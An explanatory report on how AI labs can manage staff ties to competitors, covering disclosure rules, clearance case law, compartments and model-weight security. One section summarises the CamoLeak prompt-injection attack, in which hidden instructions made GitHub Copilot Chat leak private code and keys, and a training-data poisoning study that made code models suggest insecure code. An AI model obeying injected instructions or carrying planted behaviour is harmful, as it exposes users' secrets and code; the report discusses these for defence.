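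Disclosure sometimes leads people to give up a role. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. Adam D'Angelo, who ran a company with its own chatbot service, stayed on the board. Altman said D'Angelo had been clear about the potential conflict, stepped aside from decisions when appropriate and offered to resign if the board thought it necessary.

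Staff rules can't deal with investors that are themselves competitors. Google and Amazon both build AI models and both fund Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. An investor with revenue targets presumably needs to see some revenue figures. Anthropic says a class of shares without general voting rights is held mainly by "strategic business partners." The lack of general voting rights limits these partners' control, but it doesn't necessarily limit their access to information. The investment contract has to specify which of the investor's employees may see confidential figures, and whether any of them work on competing models.

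### What California law allows

California law limits what a lab can ask staff and what it can do with their answers. The state constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government, and courts weigh how intrusive a demand is against the reason for it. A question about ties to competitors, asked only of staff who know valuable secrets, is easier to defend than a demand that every employee list their romantic partners.

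State law also bans discrimination based on marital status. A lab would risk a discrimination claim if it restricted employees married to a rival's staff but not employees living with an unmarried partner who works for a rival. In Chen v. County of Orange (2002), a state appeals court suggested that penalizing people for whom they married differs from penalizing them for being married. A careful lab would still base its rule on shared homes and close relationships, and apply it equally to married and unmarried couples. It doesn't need to ask about a partner's gender, which could reveal an employee's sexual orientation.

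Another California law lets workers claim lost wages if an employer demotes or dismisses them for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace. But in Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance (2003), an appeals court read it as protecting only rights that already existed elsewhere in the law, and ruled against a manager dismissed over a relationship with a subordinate.

In the most relevant case, Rulon-Miller v. IBM (1984), a sales manager was dating a former IBM colleague who had joined a competing office-equipment company. Her superiors knew about the relationship before they promoted her, but a new boss later called it a conflict of interest and removed her from her job. A jury awarded her $300,000, and the appeals court upheld the award. IBM had promised in its policies to respect employees' private lives unless their conduct affected their work, and she had no access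 to secrets that would have helped the competitor.

A researcher who knows how a lab trains its models is in a different position from someone selling typewriters, but IBM lost partly because it ignored its own written promises. So a lab that tells staff it will use reports only to protect secrets must not bring them up in a pay review.

California's privacy statute also requires large employers to tell staff what personal information they collect, why, and how long they intend to keep it. A lab with researchers in London has to comply with UK data protection law as well. These laws don't rule out a disclosure rule, but they are a reason to keep the form short and set a date for deleting the answers.

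### Why people leave ties out

Cleared staff do sometimes fail to report a relationship, as the contractor Benjamin Bishop did when he disguised his lover's name, but no public study appears to have measured how often this happens.

There is better evidence about reporting on coworkers. SEAD 3 tells cleared staff to report worrying behavior by colleagues, such as alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth or a refusal to follow security rules. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, a 2003 PERSEREC study of such requirements, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that people were willing to report conduct with an obvious link to security, such as giving classified documents to someone unauthorized. But people were reluctant to report personal problems such as heavy drinking, because they saw little connection to national security.

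A colleague's romantic relationship is even less obviously a security breach. A lab that asked staff to report who their coworkers were dating would probably get few reports, some of them malicious. It would do better to ask staff to report conduct, such as a coworker photographing a screen or repeatedly opening another team's files.

Employees deciding whether to report their own ties will consider what happened to the last person who did. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of losing a favorite project if they report a tie, and a 10% chance that the lab will discover it if they don't. On those numbers alone, hiding the tie is the better choice unless the punishment is more than three times as bad as losing the project. If only 5% of people who report lose a project, the punishment needs to be only more than half as bad as that loss. Few people work this out explicitly, and many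 will report simply because the rule says so. But reducing the penalty for reporting is usually easier than improving the odds of catching people, and it also makes the lab a nicer place to work.

An anonymous survey can show roughly how complete a lab's records are. The lab asks 1,000 employees whether they have a partner, close relative or housemate at a competitor. Each employee flips a coin in private, then says yes if it lands on heads or answers truthfully if it lands on tails. A yes from any one person reveals very little, because their coin may have landed on heads.

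If 58% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from staff whose coin landed heads. The other 8 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 16% of all staff have such a tie. If the lab's records list only 90 people, then roughly 56% of those with ties (90 of 160) have reported them. Because the coin makes the estimate less precise, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%, which would put the reporting rate between 41% and 90%. Repeating the survey after changing the rule would still reveal a large rise or fall in the reporting rate.

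### A sample rule

The rule below would apply to employees, directors and contractors who can see model weights, unpublished training methods or the roadmap. Everyone else would report only paid work for competitors and attempts to obtain secrets. A "listed competitor" is any company on the lab's list of competitors.

| Tie | Report required | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse, fiancé(e), live-in or exclusive partner at a listed competitor | Kind of tie, name of competitor, date it began | 10 business days | Disclosure office |
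| Parent, child, sibling or housemate at a listed competitor | Same | 10 business days | Disclosure office |
| Close friend or mentor at a listed competitor | Only for people joining the most restricted projects | Before joining | Disclosure office |
| Former colleagues and acquaintances | None | None | None |
| Shares or options in a listed competitor, including a spouse's but not funds | Company and approximate value | On joining, then before buying more | Disclosure office |
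| Paid work, advisory role or board seat at a listed competitor | Description of the role | Before accepting | Disclosure office; for directors, the independent chair |
| Job talks with a listed competitor | Directors and top executives report when they begin discussing terms; others when they accept an offer | One business day | General counsel; for directors, the independent chair |
| Promise of secrecy that prevents any report above | That the promise exists | On joining, or before signing | Outside lawyer |
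| Attempt by anyone to obtain secrets | Who asked, and what for | One business day | Security team |

The reporting deadline should run from the day the employee learns of the tie, because people don't always know at once that a brother has changed jobs. It should restart if a partner moves to a competitor, the employee joins a more sensitive project or the lab adds a company to its list. A yearly update catches what people forgot, but it is too slow by itself, because a tie that begins at a random point in the year would go unreported for six months on average.

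The deadline of ten business days is a judgment call. SEAD 3 allows only five for reporting changes to a travel plan, but a traveler knows exactly when the trip changed, and a couple may need longer to agree that they are exclusive. If they work for competing labs with similar rules, they also need time to tell each other what they are about to report.

The rule in the row on job talks needs the most legal advice. Californians are free to look for other work, so a rule that made every engineer report every interview would be hard to defend, and many could easily ignore it. Limiting early reports to people who know the whole roadmap means that few staff have to make them. The row on secrecy promises covers the situation Shivon Zilis was in as an OpenAI director. If someone can't explain a conflict, an outside lawyer can advise them to step back from a subject, and the board need not learn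 the reason.

In the defense system, contractors report to their company's security officer, according to DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*. Under RAND's framework, reports go to the insider-risk team. Staff at a lab may be more candid with a disclosure office of two or three people in the legal department, because reporting to investigators can feel like confessing. The office would tell the security team about a tie only if the tie required a restriction or if an investigation gave the team a specific reason to ask. The employee's manager would hear about the restriction but not the relationship.

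The office should also record who opens each report, and delete the report a year after the tie or the person's access ends. When the rule first takes effect, a 60-day period for reporting old ties without penalty would help, since some staff will have kept quiet about a relationship nobody had asked them to mention.

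## Deciding what to do about a reported tie

After someone reports a tie, the lab has to decide whether that person may have access to secrets, and on what conditions. Security officials call this adjudication. Most reports need only a note in a file. For the harder ones, the best-developed model is the US security clearance system, which has written criteria and publishes the reasoning for its decisions in hundreds of contested cases a year.

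### How the US clearance system decides

Adjudicators follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. The guidelines on foreign influence, personal conduct and outside activities matter most for ties.

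| Guideline | What raises a concern | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence (B) | A relationship, shared home or business interest that creates a heightened risk of pressure or a conflict of interest; failing to report a foreign tie | A country or job that makes a conflict unlikely; much stronger loyalties in the United States; contact that is both casual and infrequent; prompt reporting |
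| Personal conduct (E) | Deliberately omitting or falsifying facts; a secret that exposes the person to blackmail; breaking a written promise to an employer | Correcting the record before anyone confronts the person; bad advice from a lawyer or security officer; removing the source of pressure |
| Outside activities (L) | Work, paid or unpaid, for a foreign body, or for any organization that analyzes or publishes material on defense, intelligence or protected technology | A security office finds no conflict; the person quits after learning of the conflict |

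The adjudicator then weighs everything known about the applicant, good and bad, an approach SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. SEAD 4 lists nine factors to consider, including how serious and recent the conduct was, what motivated it and whether it is likely to happen again, but gives no formula for combining them. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

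Besides approving or denying a clearance, an adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning or with conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or counseling. When a concern arises about someone who already has a clearance, the adjudicator considers whether the person volunteered the information and answered questions truthfully, and whether to suspend their access while the case is reviewed.

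### Partners and relatives in published decisions

When the government proposes to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The published decisions leave out the applicant's name.

Dorsey (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-00341*, considered the case of a 62-year-old part-owner of a defense contractor who had held a clearance since 1991. In 2021 he began living with a woman who was a citizen of both the United States and Russia. He told his security officer about her within a few months, and later reported meeting her mother in Italy. His partner had a brother in Russia, as well as her mother, whom she spoke to at least every other day. He testified that if anyone threatened her relatives, he would go straight to the FBI.

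Dorsey accepted that the man had reported everything promptly and had deep roots in the United States, and found that nobody could use his partner's two Russian apartments to put pressure on him. Dorsey still ruled against him because his openness did not reduce the risk that Russian officials would threaten his partner's family. Dorsey did not discuss whether narrower access would have been enough, although a witness testified that the man saw classified material only at his worksite and under supervision.

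The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 24-01631* (Benson, 2026) was less open. He was a database administrator who married a Pakistani citizen in Pakistan in February 2024. Eight months later, a government questionnaire asked him to update his list of foreign contacts. He wrote that no update was needed and said the trip was for a family visit and a funeral. At the hearing he first said the marriage paperwork had been incomplete, and eventually said he had no real reason for leaving out the marriage. Benson found that the omission was intentional.

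Benson found that the applicant's wife and her parents, who all lived in Pakistan, were an unresolved concern in themselves. The applicant also lied, which gave the government another reason to deny the clearance. Being candid spared Dorsey's applicant that second problem but did not resolve the conflict.

The country and the closeness of the relationship seem to have mattered more. Matchinski (2013), applying earlier guidelines, granted a clearance to someone with an Israeli spouse and in-laws. Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02826*, granted one to a linguist who sent $680 a month to her destitute father in Taiwan. The linguist called her relationship with him toxic, and her husband, children and property were all in the United States.

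Ending a tie can help, depending on the kind of tie. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026), a professor had co-founded companies with two former students, both Chinese nationals, and had advised several Spanish institutions. He had disclosed these roles, and he resigned from two advisory boards less than two weeks after his hearing. Hale granted him a security clearance.

By contrast, in *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' appeal board reversed a decision that had favored a man with a Chinese-born wife. She had cut her video calls to her parents in China from every week or two to about once a month. The board gave this little weight because she had done it to help his application, and her relationship with her parents had not changed.

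A lab could draw the same distinction. It can check whether someone has resigned from a rival's advisory board, but not whether someone is keeping a promise to talk less about work at home. The appeal board also made clear that the man's circumstances were in question, not his conduct or character. A lab that restricts someone because of a partner's job should say the same in writing, since the employee and any colleagues who find out may otherwise take the restriction as an accusation.

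### What a lab can do

The table lists a lab's options from the mildest, a reminder, to the strictest, dismissal. A compartment is a set of information open only to people on a named list.

| Remedy | Main costs | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Written reminder, with precautions for working at home | A few minutes | Slips of the tongue; anyone who means to leak |
| Recusal from named projects or meetings | Lost expertise; colleagues may guess the reason | Use of what the person already knows; talk among teammates |
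| Removal from a compartment | Someone else must learn the work; the employee may lose a favorite project | Leaks of anything learned earlier or held elsewhere |
| Reassignment to another team | Months of lost output; possible harm to a career | Leaks of old knowledge, which friends on the former team can update |
| Loss of all access to secrets | Most of what a researcher can contribute | Leaks of anything remembered or already copied |
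| Dismissal | Legal risk; other staff may stop reporting their ties | A move to the rival, with everything the person remembers |

No remedy makes people forget what they already know. Removing someone from a compartment protects only what the lab learns afterward, so it works best for fast-moving projects, where old knowledge soon loses its value. Dismissal can be worse than doing nothing if the person then joins the partner's employer. Dismissal may be necessary after serious dishonesty, but it is a poor response to a reported tie.

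Labs should not copy the government's rule that any doubt counts against a clearance applicant. In the earlier invented example, in which six of 2,000 people with close ties leaked in a year, removing access from all 2,000 would restrict more than 330 people who would not have leaked for every one who would. The government accepts such errors because it holds that nobody has a right to a clearance. A lab that accepted them would lose much of its research staff.

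A more sensible approach is to choose the mildest remedy that protects the particular secret at risk. The remedy should have a review date, because a recusal that made sense before a launch may be pointless a week later.

### One couple, several decisions

Suppose a researcher at Lab A works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The researcher's partner plans products at Lab B, and the researcher reported the relationship on time.

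The lab can score three things from 0 to 3: the researcher's access to a piece of information, how directly the partner's role would let them use it, and how much harm a leak would do. It then multiplies the scores, because a leak causes damage only if all three are present. In this example, a result below 10 means a reminder, 10 to 19 means recusal, and 20 or more means the researcher loses all access to the information. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a real lab would need to adjust them after testing them on past cases.

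Openness gets no score because it affects how far the lab can rely on the researcher's word, not how much a leak would hurt.

| Situation | Information at risk | Access | Partner's role | Harm | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plans products | Launch plans | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Recusal from launch planning |
| Partner plans products | Training method | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Written reminder |
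| Same partner, but the researcher hid the tie | Both of the above | Same | Same | Same | 12 and 9 | Recusal, and a pause in access to the newest methods |
| Partner is a recruiter | Who is talented, and who is unhappy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | No part in hiring, pay or retention |
| Researcher is also a director | The whole roadmap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Withhold competitive plans, or leave the board |

In the original case, the researcher can carry on with pretraining. A product planner could use a launch date the next morning, but would struggle to use a training method or even recognize which details were valuable. So the lab keeps the researcher out of launch meetings and reminds them to take work calls in a separate room and lock their screen. This arrangement puts little burden on the lab. The partner could still pass a description of the method to a colleague who understood it, and the lab accepts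 that risk.

If the researcher hid the relationship, the scores stay the same, since neither person's job has changed. But only the reminder protected the training method, and a reminder depends on trusting the researcher. The lab should first check that its rule was clear and that it asked about such relationships. Under SEAD 4, correcting an omission before being confronted counts in a person's favor, and a lab could treat a report made five weeks late much like one made on time.

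A false "no" on the yearly form is more serious. The lab could pause the researcher's access to the newest methods for up to ten business days while the disclosure office hears an explanation. If the researcher lied deliberately, the lab could reasonably remove them from that compartment and give them a final warning, then dismiss them for a second lie. The lie would not show that anything had leaked. Benson's applicant hid a marriage, and nobody alleged that he had given away a secret.

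The recruiter's result is 12, the same as the product planner's, but it calls for a different remedy. A recruiter would have little use for training methods but would find it very useful to have a list of the best people on the pretraining team, with a note of who has just missed a promotion. The researcher can therefore attend launch meetings but should not sit on hiring panels or see pay data. The reminder should also mention project code names, which a recruiter could use to get other candidates to reveal more.

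A researcher who is also a director sees far more, and recusal is harder because launch plans affect budgets, fundraising and almost everything else a board discusses. The independent chair could withhold papers on competitive plans and ask the director to leave when the board discusses them. If that left too little for the director to oversee, resigning from the board would be better.

A change in the partner's job could matter more than any of these. If the partner moved to Lab B's pretraining team, the partner's score for the training method would rise from 1 to 3, raising the result from 9 to 27. The researcher would then have to leave the compartment, which in practice might mean leaving the team.

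The scores look more exact than they are. If another reviewer gave the product planner a 2 instead of a 3, the result for launch plans would drop from 12 to 8 and recusal would no longer be required. Two people should score each case separately and discuss any difference. The employee should get the reasons in writing, a chance to correct the facts, and an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision.

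### How well the clearance system works

Contested cases are slow. Among the decisions above, the linguist waited 33 months from application to decision, the professor 35 and the database administrator 39. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01531* (Katauskas, 2026), a medical translator who had given conflicting accounts of his relationships waited 40 months before being denied a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00407* (Foreman, 2026), a national security analyst waited 51 months. Most applications never reach a hearing, so these waits are not typical, and a government shutdown delayed two of the cases by several weeks. Still, several generations of AI models would be released during even the shortest of these waits.

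The analyst's case also shows how honesty can add to an applicant's troubles. She was born in Moldova, and to be "abundantly transparent" she listed a friend of her mother's who had once stayed the night. The government made this friend the subject of one of the 13 allegations she had to answer. Foreman granted the clearance, but other applicants might learn from her experience to list less.

Security clearance hearing decisions cannot be used to calculate an overall denial rate, because they leave out everyone the government approved without a dispute. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, counted 627 published cases in one annual review. Money problems outnumbered all other issues combined, so foreign partners and relatives were a minority of these cases. Most of the denials over money problems stood.

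Vetting has failed in some famous cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie detector tests while spying for Moscow. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. His superiors had already warned him about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. Vetting can't stop someone who passes and later decides to leak, or who wants to impress friends.

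Wrongful denials are much harder to find. Someone without access has no secrets to leak, so nobody can learn whether the denial was necessary. The case of the man with the Chinese-born wife at least shows how far judgments can differ. A judge granted the clearance in December 2025, and the appeal board reversed it 11 weeks later on largely the same evidence.

#### Unequal treatment by national origin

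SEAD 4 bars discrimination by national origin, but adjudicators must consider which country an applicant's relatives live in. Under the appeal board's precedents, applicants with relatives in a country hostile to the United States face a "very heavy burden." An engineer who calls her parents in Beijing every week will therefore have a harder time getting a clearance than an equally loyal colleague who calls his in Madrid. Hale found no heightened risk from Spain, although the decision notes that friendly nations have also spied on the United States, especially in science and technology.

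Defenders of this approach can point out that some governments threaten people's families, and that Spain's is not known for it. The effect still falls mostly on immigrants and those who marry them. A handful of published decisions can't show whether adjudicators also add bias of their own. Testing that would require comparing approval rates for people with similar jobs and equally close relatives in the same countries.

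A lab can judge a reported tie to a competitor by where an employee's partner works, without considering the partner's nationality. Many leading AI researchers were born in China, and a lab that assessed its staff by their relatives' countries would invite discrimination claims and drive away people it needs. It can instead ask everyone to report threats or approaches, and offer help to anyone whose family is pressured.

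### Clearances for AI lab staff

Some security researchers want the government to help vet AI lab employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures at RAND's two highest levels, ISL4 and ISL5. They think labs might need government help to carry out some of the measures at these levels, and advise labs that may eventually need those measures to start planning now. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities, but the experts behind it did not rank this among their ten most important priorities.

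The US government already has a system for vetting private-sector employees. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out how the government handles contractors' clearance cases, and its current version contains the SEAD 4 guidelines. But clearances cover classified information and sensitive government positions, and work on a lab's training methods ordinarily involves neither. Extending the system to this work would require a new legal category or an arrangement that labs join voluntarily.

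The strongest argument in favor is that labs face foreign intelligence services and lack the means to investigate them. The government can check a name against intelligence files that no company can see. It can also prosecute people who lie on its forms, whereas a lab can do little more than fire them. If labs accepted vetting done for another lab, researchers who changed jobs would not have to repeat it.

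But clearances are generally open only to US citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of the field's best researchers. Long waits for clearance would hurt a lab that wants someone to start next month. The government would also gain a say over who may work at a private company, including one it is in a dispute with.

Clearances are also poorly suited to ties between American labs. SEAD 4 would flag a researcher's mother-in-law in Shanghai but not a husband who works at a rival American lab. Its guideline on outside activities covers work for some American organizations, but only the applicant's own work. SEAD 4 would be more useful for checking a person's record, since it treats an earlier release of an employer's proprietary information as a warning sign.

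A limited version seems easier to defend. The government could offer checks for the few dozen people at each lab who can copy model weights, since foreign states are the most likely to recruit or coerce an insider to get them. The lab would still decide what to do about employees' partners and housemates who work at competitors, and about shares in those companies, because it knows which of its secrets a competitor could use.

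## Limiting what any one person can pass on

A disclosure office can act only on the ties it knows about, so if a researcher doesn't disclose a partner at a rival lab, nobody will take the researcher off launch planning or suggest taking work calls in another room. Restricting access still helps, because the researcher can't pass on a training method they never learned. It also reduces the damage from a careless remark at a party, a hacked account, or a theft by someone with no tie to any competitor. If a lab limits a project to the people who need it, it doesn't have to ask everyone else whom they live with.

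The drawback is that researchers often make progress by combining each other's results. A lab has to decide how much of this collaboration to give up, and for which secrets.

### What RAND's levels require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defense for algorithmic insights and make them stricter at each level from ISL2 to ISL5. They illustrate the difference with one request in an imaginary lab. The training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data.

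| Level | How Chen gets an answer | What someone could learn through Chen or Chen's account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Reads the full recipe, which any employee can open | The recipe and every other team's secrets |
| ISL2 | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the training team's leader | The data team's secrets and the summary |
| ISL3 | Receives a summary without the techniques themselves, through a channel that logs it | The same, but requests to several compartments set off an alert |
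| ISL4 | Receives the summary after two members of the recipe's compartment approve it | The same, even if an intruder controls all the data team's servers |
| ISL5 | Applies through an administrator and never learns who works on the recipe | The same, with no network connecting the two teams |

Chen learns about the same amount at every level from ISL2 up. The levels above ISL2 mainly stop people from getting more than the lab chose to give them. A lab that worries mostly about honest staff talking to their partners therefore gets much of the benefit from ISL2, the cheapest step, but a lab that expects spies needs the higher levels too.

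At ISL2, managers share sensitive results only with people who need them. This depends on the managers' judgment and on a habit of asking why someone wants to know. Without that habit, a colleague may paste the recipe behind a result into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes a reported 2023 breach in which a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

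ISL3 turns the habit into formal compartments. Each has a written list of members, its own confidentiality agreement and a code name that reveals nothing about the work. The lab's computer systems enforce the list, so taking someone off it ends their access to the files. Staff can't use personal devices or USB drives for AI research, and administrators get special access only for a particular task and a limited time. An insider-threat program adds background screening, spot checks and software that looks for unusual behavior.

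Each lab has to decide where to draw the boundaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating model designs from methods of preparing data, or current abilities from future research plans.

ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so a key stolen from one doesn't open another. The most sensitive material requires two people to open it, which makes it hard for a lone employee to download files unnoticed, but either person can still describe the contents at home. The operating system also tracks restricted files, and if Chen copies part of the summary into a new document, the same restrictions apply to that document. Another ISL4 measure is rotating people through powerful roles. This can expose misuse when a colleague takes over someone's duties, but it partly works against compartments because the colleague may learn new secrets.

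At ISL5, people with access to the most sensitive insights need a government clearance or an equivalent. They work in only one compartment, may have to wait before moving to another, and can't work on the insights from home. Some might have to live on site, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. Few engineers with partners would accept such a job, whether or not the partner works at a rival lab.

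Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think defense contractors and other security-conscious companies already have measures like those at ISL3. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a lab operates.

### Two hundred researchers and five techniques

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers and five key techniques. It can teach everyone all five, or split the researchers into five compartments of 40 and teach each compartment a different technique. It can also make five compartments of 38 and teach the remaining 10 people all five techniques, so that somebody can combine the results.

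The table assumes that each researcher independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deliberately leaking everything they know.

| | Everyone knows all five | Five compartments of 40 | Five compartments of 38, plus 10 people who know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the full set | 200 | 0 | 10 |
| People who know any given technique | 200 | 40 | 48 |
| Most that one leaker can reveal | Five techniques | One technique | Five if the leaker is one of the 10, otherwise one |
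| Yearly chance of at least one leak | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Yearly chance that all five leak | 18% | About 1 in 11 million | 1% |

In this example, compartments reduce how much the lab loses in a leak, but they don't make a leak less likely. In the third arrangement, nearly all the risk of losing the full set comes from the 10 people who know everything, so the lab should pay most attention to their ties.

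The 1-in-11-million figure is far too optimistic for a real lab, because people don't always leak independently. In CERT's cases of intellectual property theft, some thieves recruited colleagues to steal with them. A group with one member in each compartment could reveal all five techniques. Friends from different compartments may also tell each other about their work.

Strict compartments prevent useful conversations. Two hundred people form 19,900 possible pairs, and dividing them into five equal compartments separates 16,000 of those pairs. Nobody can then check whether a new way of cleaning data makes the training method unstable, or whether two modest techniques work unusually well together. Two teams might also repeat the same failed experiment because neither has heard about the other's.

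Summaries like Chen's recover some of this, but they take time to write. If each of 200 researchers asks another compartment one question a month and a safe answer takes four hours to prepare, the answers take 800 hours a month, roughly the full working time of five researchers. Summaries also only help people who already know what to ask.

### Why weights are easier to lock up

Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. They can query, test or adjust it through software that never gives them the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) bases much of the protection it proposes on this. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the same classes of attacker as the levels for insights.

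Starting at SL2, the lab keeps weights on servers and off laptops. It also either prevents copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them. SL3 reduces the number of people with access, requires more than one person to authorize sensitive actions, and limits the remaining users to interfaces designed to prevent copying. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. At SL5, the lab keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when it needs them to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet achieve SL5.

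Limiting how fast data can leave a lab works well against the loss of large files, but not small ones. At 100 kilobytes a second, the 2 terabytes of weights at the imaginary lab described earlier would take about 230 days to leave, while the 2-kilobyte description of its training method would take 0.02 seconds.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they could prevent theft without much inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and cause severe disruption. The size of a lab's ordinary traffic may explain part of the dispute. A service that sends customers 10 million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 40 megabytes a second, or 2 terabytes in 14 hours. A lab could instead set a low limit on each machine, but it would still have to watch for a thief who takes a little from many machines.

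The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted that a lab couldn't keep them secure without cutting the number to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces make this less of a dilemma by letting hundreds of researchers use a model while only a few people can access the weights themselves.

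Controls on access to model weights do little to protect ideas. RAND explained that a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, is harder to protect than its weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. Many more people need to know it, including researchers trying to improve the model and engineers trying to make it run faster. People can use weights through an interface without seeing them, but they have to know how a training method works to improve it.

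### Assistants that can read too much

Compartments also fail if an internal AI assistant can read files that its user can't. An engineer who asks it why a job is running slowly might get settings from another team's secret recipe and mention them to a friend without realizing they were restricted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security specialists at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about this risk.

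The cited examples are demonstrations by researchers. In 2025, researchers showed that an attack called CamoLeak could extract source code and access keys from other people's private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant. The attack used prompt injection, which means feeding the assistant hidden instructions that did not come from its user. In 2021, another team added specially written files to the training data of code-completion models, which then suggested insecure code in situations the team had chosen. Neither demonstration involved a technique leaking between teams at an AI lab, but CamoLeak shows that an outsider can exploit an assistant's broad access.

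The lab can make the assistant check the user's permissions before it opens each file, but this isn't enough if the assistant was trained on restricted code, because its weights may contain the information and file permissions don't apply to them. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that the lab review any use of sensitive insights as training data and give the resulting model the same protections as the insights. At ISL4, they would also ban assistants that send code to an outside company.

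A lab can test with little effort whether its assistant reveals a compartment's work to people without access to it. Someone outside the compartment asks the assistant about that work in twenty different ways, and a member of the compartment checks the answers.

### Suppliers with several labs as customers

Data-labeling companies hire people to write and grade the examples labs use in training. The instructions can reveal what a lab wants its next model to do and where the current one fails. If the same company works for two labs, a project manager there may learn about both labs' plans, even without a friend or partner at either.

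In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, and hired its chief executive. Scale's customers had included Google and OpenAI, so a competitor now owned almost half of a company that had some information about how they trained their models. Later that month, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. These events show how a shared supplier can expose secrets, but they don't establish that any lab used a rival's information.

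Contractors can also give outsiders access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than obtaining its weights, but it would let a competitor study what the model can do.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, present a similar problem because they may see unreleased models from several labs. RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on how to give evaluators access safely, and its paper includes a matrix that relates types of access to their risks (RUSI, 2026). A lab could make a similar matrix for its other suppliers, since a company that grades answers needs much less information than one that hosts the lab's code.

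Labs can require a supplier to use separate staff for each competing client and can divide a task so that no team sees all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have labs at ISL5 use different suppliers for different compartments. This limits what any one supplier can reveal, but more companies then know at least one secret.

### Where labs stood in 2025 and 2026

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It identifies preventing unauthorized access to model weights as a common element. Bengio and colleagues also count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. They note that most AI risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

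A lab could keep a promise to protect its weights and still let every researcher read every training method. Promises to protect weights may not cover all insiders either. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the security standard did not have to stop some insiders who had access to systems that process weights. That exclusion also matters for outside attacks, because a hacker who takes over an insider's account gets the insider's access.

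The available outside assessments of lab security are rough. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or working toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three years, and called the estimate personal because labs don't publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap* later put leading companies at about SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but neither source reports a lab-by-lab audit.

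Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Under RAND's framework, a lab that allows this has not reached SL2, whatever other protections it has.

Less information is available about how labs restrict ideas. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened staff access to sensitive algorithms and new products, a practice known as "information tenting." During work on its o1 model, employees had to check that colleagues were also on the project before discussing it in shared office space. This is close to what RAND describes at ISL2 and ISL3. But the restrictions apparently didn't cover everything, given the shared code repository described earlier, though OpenAI says the repository excludes much of its most sensitive work.

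### Whether the protection is worth the lost research

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about the measures most harmful to productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture. Both sides generally accepted that strict security would be very expensive and that it was needed against strong attackers, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify it.

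Opinions also differed by professional background. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential protection against foreign states. Only one participant specialized in AI research, so the group had little direct experience of the work that compartments would slow down.

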